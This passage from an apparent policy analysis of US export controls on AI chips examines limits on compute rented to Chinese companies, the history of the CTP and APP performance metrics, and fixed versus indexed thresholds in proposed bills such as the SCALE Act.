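The limit on rented computing power has the advantage of covering inference as well as training, but 757 H100s can still do a lot of inference. If half of them generated text at the rate in the LMSYS tests, about 2,170 tokens per second each, they would produce around 70 billion tokens a day. Because the limit doesn't count memory, a customer who wants inference would choose the chips with the most memory bandwidth per unit of TPP. BIS could discourage this by adding a limit on total memory bandwidth, as it did for individual chips in January.

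### Effects on data centres in allied countries

A data centre in Germany or Japan can still buy American chips and rent them to Chinese companies, but it needs a licence above 12 million TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators, investors and suppliers to review their customers even for data centres in allied countries. A European carmaker with a Chinese parent company counts as a Chinese customer. WilmerHale adds that data centres abroad run by American companies are not exempt.

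WilmerHale also calls the threshold "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule let small buyers import more than twice as much each year without a licence. The comparison is imperfect, because that exception excluded Chinese companies and the new limit counts only what Chinese and other listed companies rent. A data centre with no such customers can be any size without reaching the limit. For most operators, the paperwork is a larger burden than the limit itself, because they have to prove that they don't have those customers.

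The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. The requirement applies however the data centre uses the chips, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Suppliers who use that exception must send BIS monthly reports of the product, TPP, quantity and parties to each sale, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). These reports would let BIS add up the TPP going to each American company in the five countries. Brazil and Singapore could reasonably complain that the rule favours American cloud companies over their own, which need a licence to buy the same chips.

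BIS's legal authority is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its power to control access through the cloud, but Congress hasn't passed it. An operator could argue that BIS wouldn't have needed the bill if existing law already covered renting. BIS answers that it regulates the chips, which are American technology wherever they are, and that the new control is a "logical extension" of existing ones. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for a foreign data centre that bought its chips legally years ago and now wants to change customers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million figure and the way BIS adds up linked sites to be among the main issues.

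## Revising a threshold as hardware improves

Chips get faster every year, but a limit such as 4,800 TPP stays fixed until officials change it. The United States has dealt with this problem before, in its export controls on whole computers. Since 1996 it has coordinated those controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses.

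### Composite Theoretical Performance

For more than a decade before 2006, officials scored computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list as it stood around 2001, gives the calculation. In outline:

1. Find how many operations per second each arithmetic unit can do at each word length (the older term for bit length).
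2. Multiply each rate by a weight, 1/3 + bits ÷ 96, and keep the highest result for each unit.
3. Take the fastest unit's score in full and add a fraction of every other unit's score.

The fraction was 0.75 for units that shared memory. For units linked only by data channels, it fell from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of units grew. Computers on an ordinary local network didn't count as one machine.

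In January 1996 the United States raised the level below which most exports needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors. More increases followed for countries such as China and Russia:

| Date | Limit without an individual licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
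| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, from 2,000 to 190,000, doubling about every 11 months. In July 1999 the government promised to review the limits every six months. In the Federal Register notice of March 2000, it justified one of the new levels on the grounds that computers of that speed were widely on sale. It used a similar argument for the 2002 increase. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the administration expected large numbers of fast computers to reach the market that year, many of them with 32 Intel Itanium processors, and thought other countries would sell them if American companies didn't.

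A 32-processor machine reaches 190,000 MTOPS if each processor scores about 7,800. One such processor exceeded 6,500 MTOPS, the level at which a whole computer still went on the control list, although exporters could ship most listed machines under an exception. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2000 to raise the listing level to 28,000 MTOPS, but the American rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002), came 15 months later. At its current growth rate, the TPP of the best AI chips would nearly double in 15 months.

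A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the threshold. According to GAO (2002), the justification had to cover foreign supply of such computers, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, concluded that China, India and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, which undercut the case for the 1996 increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) called the January 2001 change inadequately justified, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the limit set under the next measure didn't fully meet the law's requirements either.

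### The change to Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which Wassenaar members had agreed on four months earlier:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The metric multiplies peak 64-bit operations per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is given in trillions, or weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The new limit of 0.75 WT replaced 190,000 MTOPS. It equals 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second on ordinary processors and about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

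BIS wanted to separate vector supercomputers, which mattered most for national security, from clusters of cheap processors that anyone could buy. China already had such clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. CTP was also hard to calculate, and it gave too much credit for short formats:

| Bits per value | Weight in CTP | Weight in APP | Weight in TPP, relative to 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
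| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

A processor that does twice as many operations each time the bit length halves has the same TPP at every length, but its CTP is twice as high at 16 bits as at 64. The bureau estimated that counting short formats overstated some computers' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It had also heard proposals to add memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but these had definitional problems or needed confidential data from manufacturers.

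By then the control affected very few sales. BIS expected the new limit to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90%, or six applications, over the next six months. It also had to replace old values in about 20 places in its regulations. One was an exemption for computers of 500 MTOPS or less, which had had no effect since the control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998.

The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the APP limit in 2011, and three more increases followed (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014; Federal Register, 2016). APP is still in use, and AMD publishes an APP value for each of its server processors (AMD, 2026).

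However, APP is a poor measure of AI chips because it ignores operations shorter than 64 bits. An H100 does 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives an APP of about 20 WT at the lower weight, 27 times the 2006 limit. But a chip without 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, no matter how many 8-bit operations it can do. When BIS set limits for AI chips in 2022, it had to resume counting the short formats it had dropped in 2006.

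### How fast the TPP limits are ageing

The same thing is happening to the current limits on individual chips:

| Chip | TPP | 4,800 as a share | 21,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 30% | 133% |
| GB200, per GPU (2024) | 40,000 | 12% | 53% |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 3.4% | 15% |

The next table projects these shares forward from Rubin at two growth rates. The faster rate, 72% a year, comes from the earlier fit to the TPP of Nvidia's main data-centre chips from 2016 to 2026. The slower rate, 35% a year, is Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for 32-bit throughput.

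| Event | At 72% a year | At 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 falls to 1% of the best chip | 2028 | 2030 |
| 21,000 falls to 5% of the best chip | 2028 | 2030 |
| 21,000 falls to 1% of the best chip | 2031 | 2035 |

Gaming cards have already passed the lower limit. By the usual figures, Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 had a TPP of about 2,300, the RTX 4090 of 2022 about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 of 2025 about 6,700. The 4090 was therefore over the limit when BIS adopted TPP in October 2023, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. TPP grew about 28% a year across the three cards, and at that rate gaming cards would reach 21,000 in 2029. Between the last two cards it grew only about 11% a year, and at that rate they would reach 21,000 in about 2036.

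### A fixed number with scheduled review

The table compares three rules for single chips. It assumes that the best American chip's TPP starts at 140,000 and grows 72% a year, while the best Chinese chip's TPP starts at the Ascend 910C's level of about 12,640 and grows 35% a year. The Chinese growth rate is only illustrative.

| Rule | Highest TPP allowed, 2026 | Highest TPP allowed, 2028 | Best American chip as a multiple, 2026 | Best American chip as a multiple, 2028 |
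|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Half of the best American chip | 70,000 | 207,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 110% of the best Chinese chip | 13,900 | 25,300 | 10 | 16 |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill from six senators, three from each party, would set fixed thresholds. It would make BIS refuse every licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The density test would catch the hypothetical one-die B200 described earlier, because a TPP of 18,000 on a die about the size of the H100's would give it a density of about 22.

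BIS could not change the values until two years after it and other departments had sent Congress an AI strategy, and a committee of government departments would have to approve any change by majority vote. Chip makers would know the limits years ahead, and the gap between the best allowed chip and the best chip overall would widen with every generation.

The bill also bars data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more if their makers first marketed them after 1 January 2026. An H200 could still get a licence, while a 2027 chip with a third of its TPP couldn't. Nvidia would have a reason to keep making the H200 for years and to improve it without changing its name.

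Scheduled reviews can undo the main advantage of a fixed threshold. The reviews that began in 1999 were based largely on the hardware already on sale, so the limit followed the market upwards. Reviewing a threshold this way has much the same effect as indexing it to the market, except that the changes come late.

### A ratio to the best chip

In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended sales of the H20 to China by calling it Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and President Trump suggested allowing a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Either approach would raise the limit as American chips improved. Half the performance of a GB200 GPU is 20,000 TPP, but half that of a Rubin is 70,000, equal to 4.4 H100s. The ratio between American chips and those sold to China would stay the same while the absolute difference grew.

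Nvidia could easily plan around such a rule because it knows its own future products. It could also raise the limit by persuading BIS to accept Rubin's compressed rate. The best chip's TPP would then rise from 140,000 to 200,000, and the limit for chips sold to China would rise from 70,000 to 100,000.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued in an August letter that a limit based on American chips would let Chinese AI develop far faster. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed tying the limit to the best chip China can make at commercial scale. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), would set the limit each year at no more than 110% of that chip's performance in processing, interconnect bandwidth and memory. The Chinese chip would count only if a factory in China made it in quantities that could meet at least 25% of demand from China and the bill's other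 countries of concern.

If the Ascend 910C qualified and officials applied the 110% to each measure separately, the limits would be about 13,900 TPP and 3,520 GB/s of memory bandwidth. An H100 would exceed the TPP limit, and an H20 would exceed the memory bandwidth limit, at 4,000 GB/s, although its TPP is less than a fifth of the limit.

The 910C might not qualify, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 600,000 of them in 2025, which is at least a quarter of the demand only if total demand was 2.4 million chips or less. Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million units of one Nvidia graphics card alone. If no Chinese chip qualifies, the bill requires officials to deny all applications. Another clause forbids lowering the limit from one year to the next without a written finding of a specific national security threat. The bill doesn't specify which clause applies if a Chinese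 chip qualifies one year and not the next.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* quotes Moolenaar as saying that objective metrics would give American business a level playing field. Exporters would find these metrics hard to predict, however, because outside estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four and part of the official assessment could be classified. Beijing could also influence the result by hiding Huawei's production to keep Nvidia out, or by exaggerating it to get better Nvidia chips.

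### Named products and their equivalents

BIS sometimes bases a threshold on an existing product. In April 2025 it used the specifications of Nvidia's H20 as the limit. The Federal Register summary of its January 2026 rule describes the eligible chips as the Nvidia H200 "and its equivalents", along with less advanced chips, though the regulation itself uses numbers. Basing a threshold on a product suits officials who need to act quickly, and it affects the gap in the same way as a fixed number until they change the list.

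If a rule lists allowed chips by name, the maker of a listed chip knows that chip is allowed, while its competitors have to guess what counts as equivalent. The H20 and the H100 also each come in more than one version, and a list that gives only the name would allow them all. The list therefore needs each version's specifications as well, which makes it mostly a set of numeric limits.

### A limit on total quantity

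BIS already limits totals in its rules on rented computing power and on sales to China. The limit on sales to China is half of each product's American sales, which Lawfare points out would still let China buy a very large number of chips. Moolenaar wants to limit China's total computing power. His 2025 letter proposed a cap of 10% of the American total, and the SCALE Act would require officials to presume denial for any licence that took China and the other countries of concern above 5%.

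Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have ended up already put China at about 14% of the American total. The SCALE Act would also count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Unless the official estimates are much lower than Epoch AI's, the act's 5% limit would put every application under a presumption of denial from the first day, and the 110% rule would have little effect.

A cap on the total is the only one of the four designs that directly limits the gap in computing power. It is also the least predictable for sellers, because whether a company gets a licence depends on its competitors' sales and Huawei's production. Chinese buyers could evade it by smuggling chips or by hiding data centres and rentals from the count.

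A fixed limit on total computing power also covers fewer chips as hardware improves. If the TPP of the best chips grows 72% a year, the 12 million TPP limit on rented computing power would equal about 10 of them in 2030, roughly one server.

### Do fixed limits catch ordinary products?

The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that static thresholds quickly fall behind the market and need repeated changes. In an extreme case under the old computer rules, the United States still had a separate limit of 6 MTOPS in 2006 for countries it accused of supporting terrorism. That is roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985, so any new PC exceeded it. BIS kept the limit and converted it to 0.00001 WT.

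An exemption can keep a threshold from catching consumer goods as they improve. BIS's exemption for chips not meant for data centres stops at 4,800 TPP, and the best gaming cards now exceed that limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption has no upper limit, so the Act would never catch a gaming card. But Chinese companies could then fill data centres with powerful graphics cards, and their order for 3 million suggests they would.

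The complaint is weaker for data-centre chips. A chip that is common in America isn't common in China unless another supplier can provide it. In 2006, Chinese engineers could build clusters from widely available processors, so a strict limit on such computers achieved little. Today, Huawei's 910C is well above 4,800 TPP, but Huawei can't make enough of them. The 4,800 limit will therefore keep denying China computing power until Huawei's output catches up with demand, even if 4,800 becomes a small fraction of the best American chip's TPP.

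### Do indexed limits let ever stronger chips through?

A limit tied to the best American chip certainly does. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,700 H100s, or 59 million TPP. The number of the best permitted chips that a Chinese company would need for the same run depends on the rule:

| Rule | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 21,000 TPP | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Half of the best American chip | 840 | 280 |

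These figures assume the same utilisation and a developer who can train in whichever format sets each chip's TPP. The fall from 840 to 280 matters if the control is meant to prevent a particular capability, such as training a model that could help design weapons, because an indexed limit brings that capability closer every year. If the control is meant to keep American companies ahead, a constant ratio does that, and a fixed limit becomes stricter than necessary.

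The complaint is weaker against a limit tied to Chinese chips, because China can already make nearly the same chip in quantity before the limit rises. The imports would mostly add to the number of chips China has. The larger risk is that officials overrate Huawei's best chip or its output in one year, because the SCALE Act's clause against lowering the limit would make the mistake hard to reverse.
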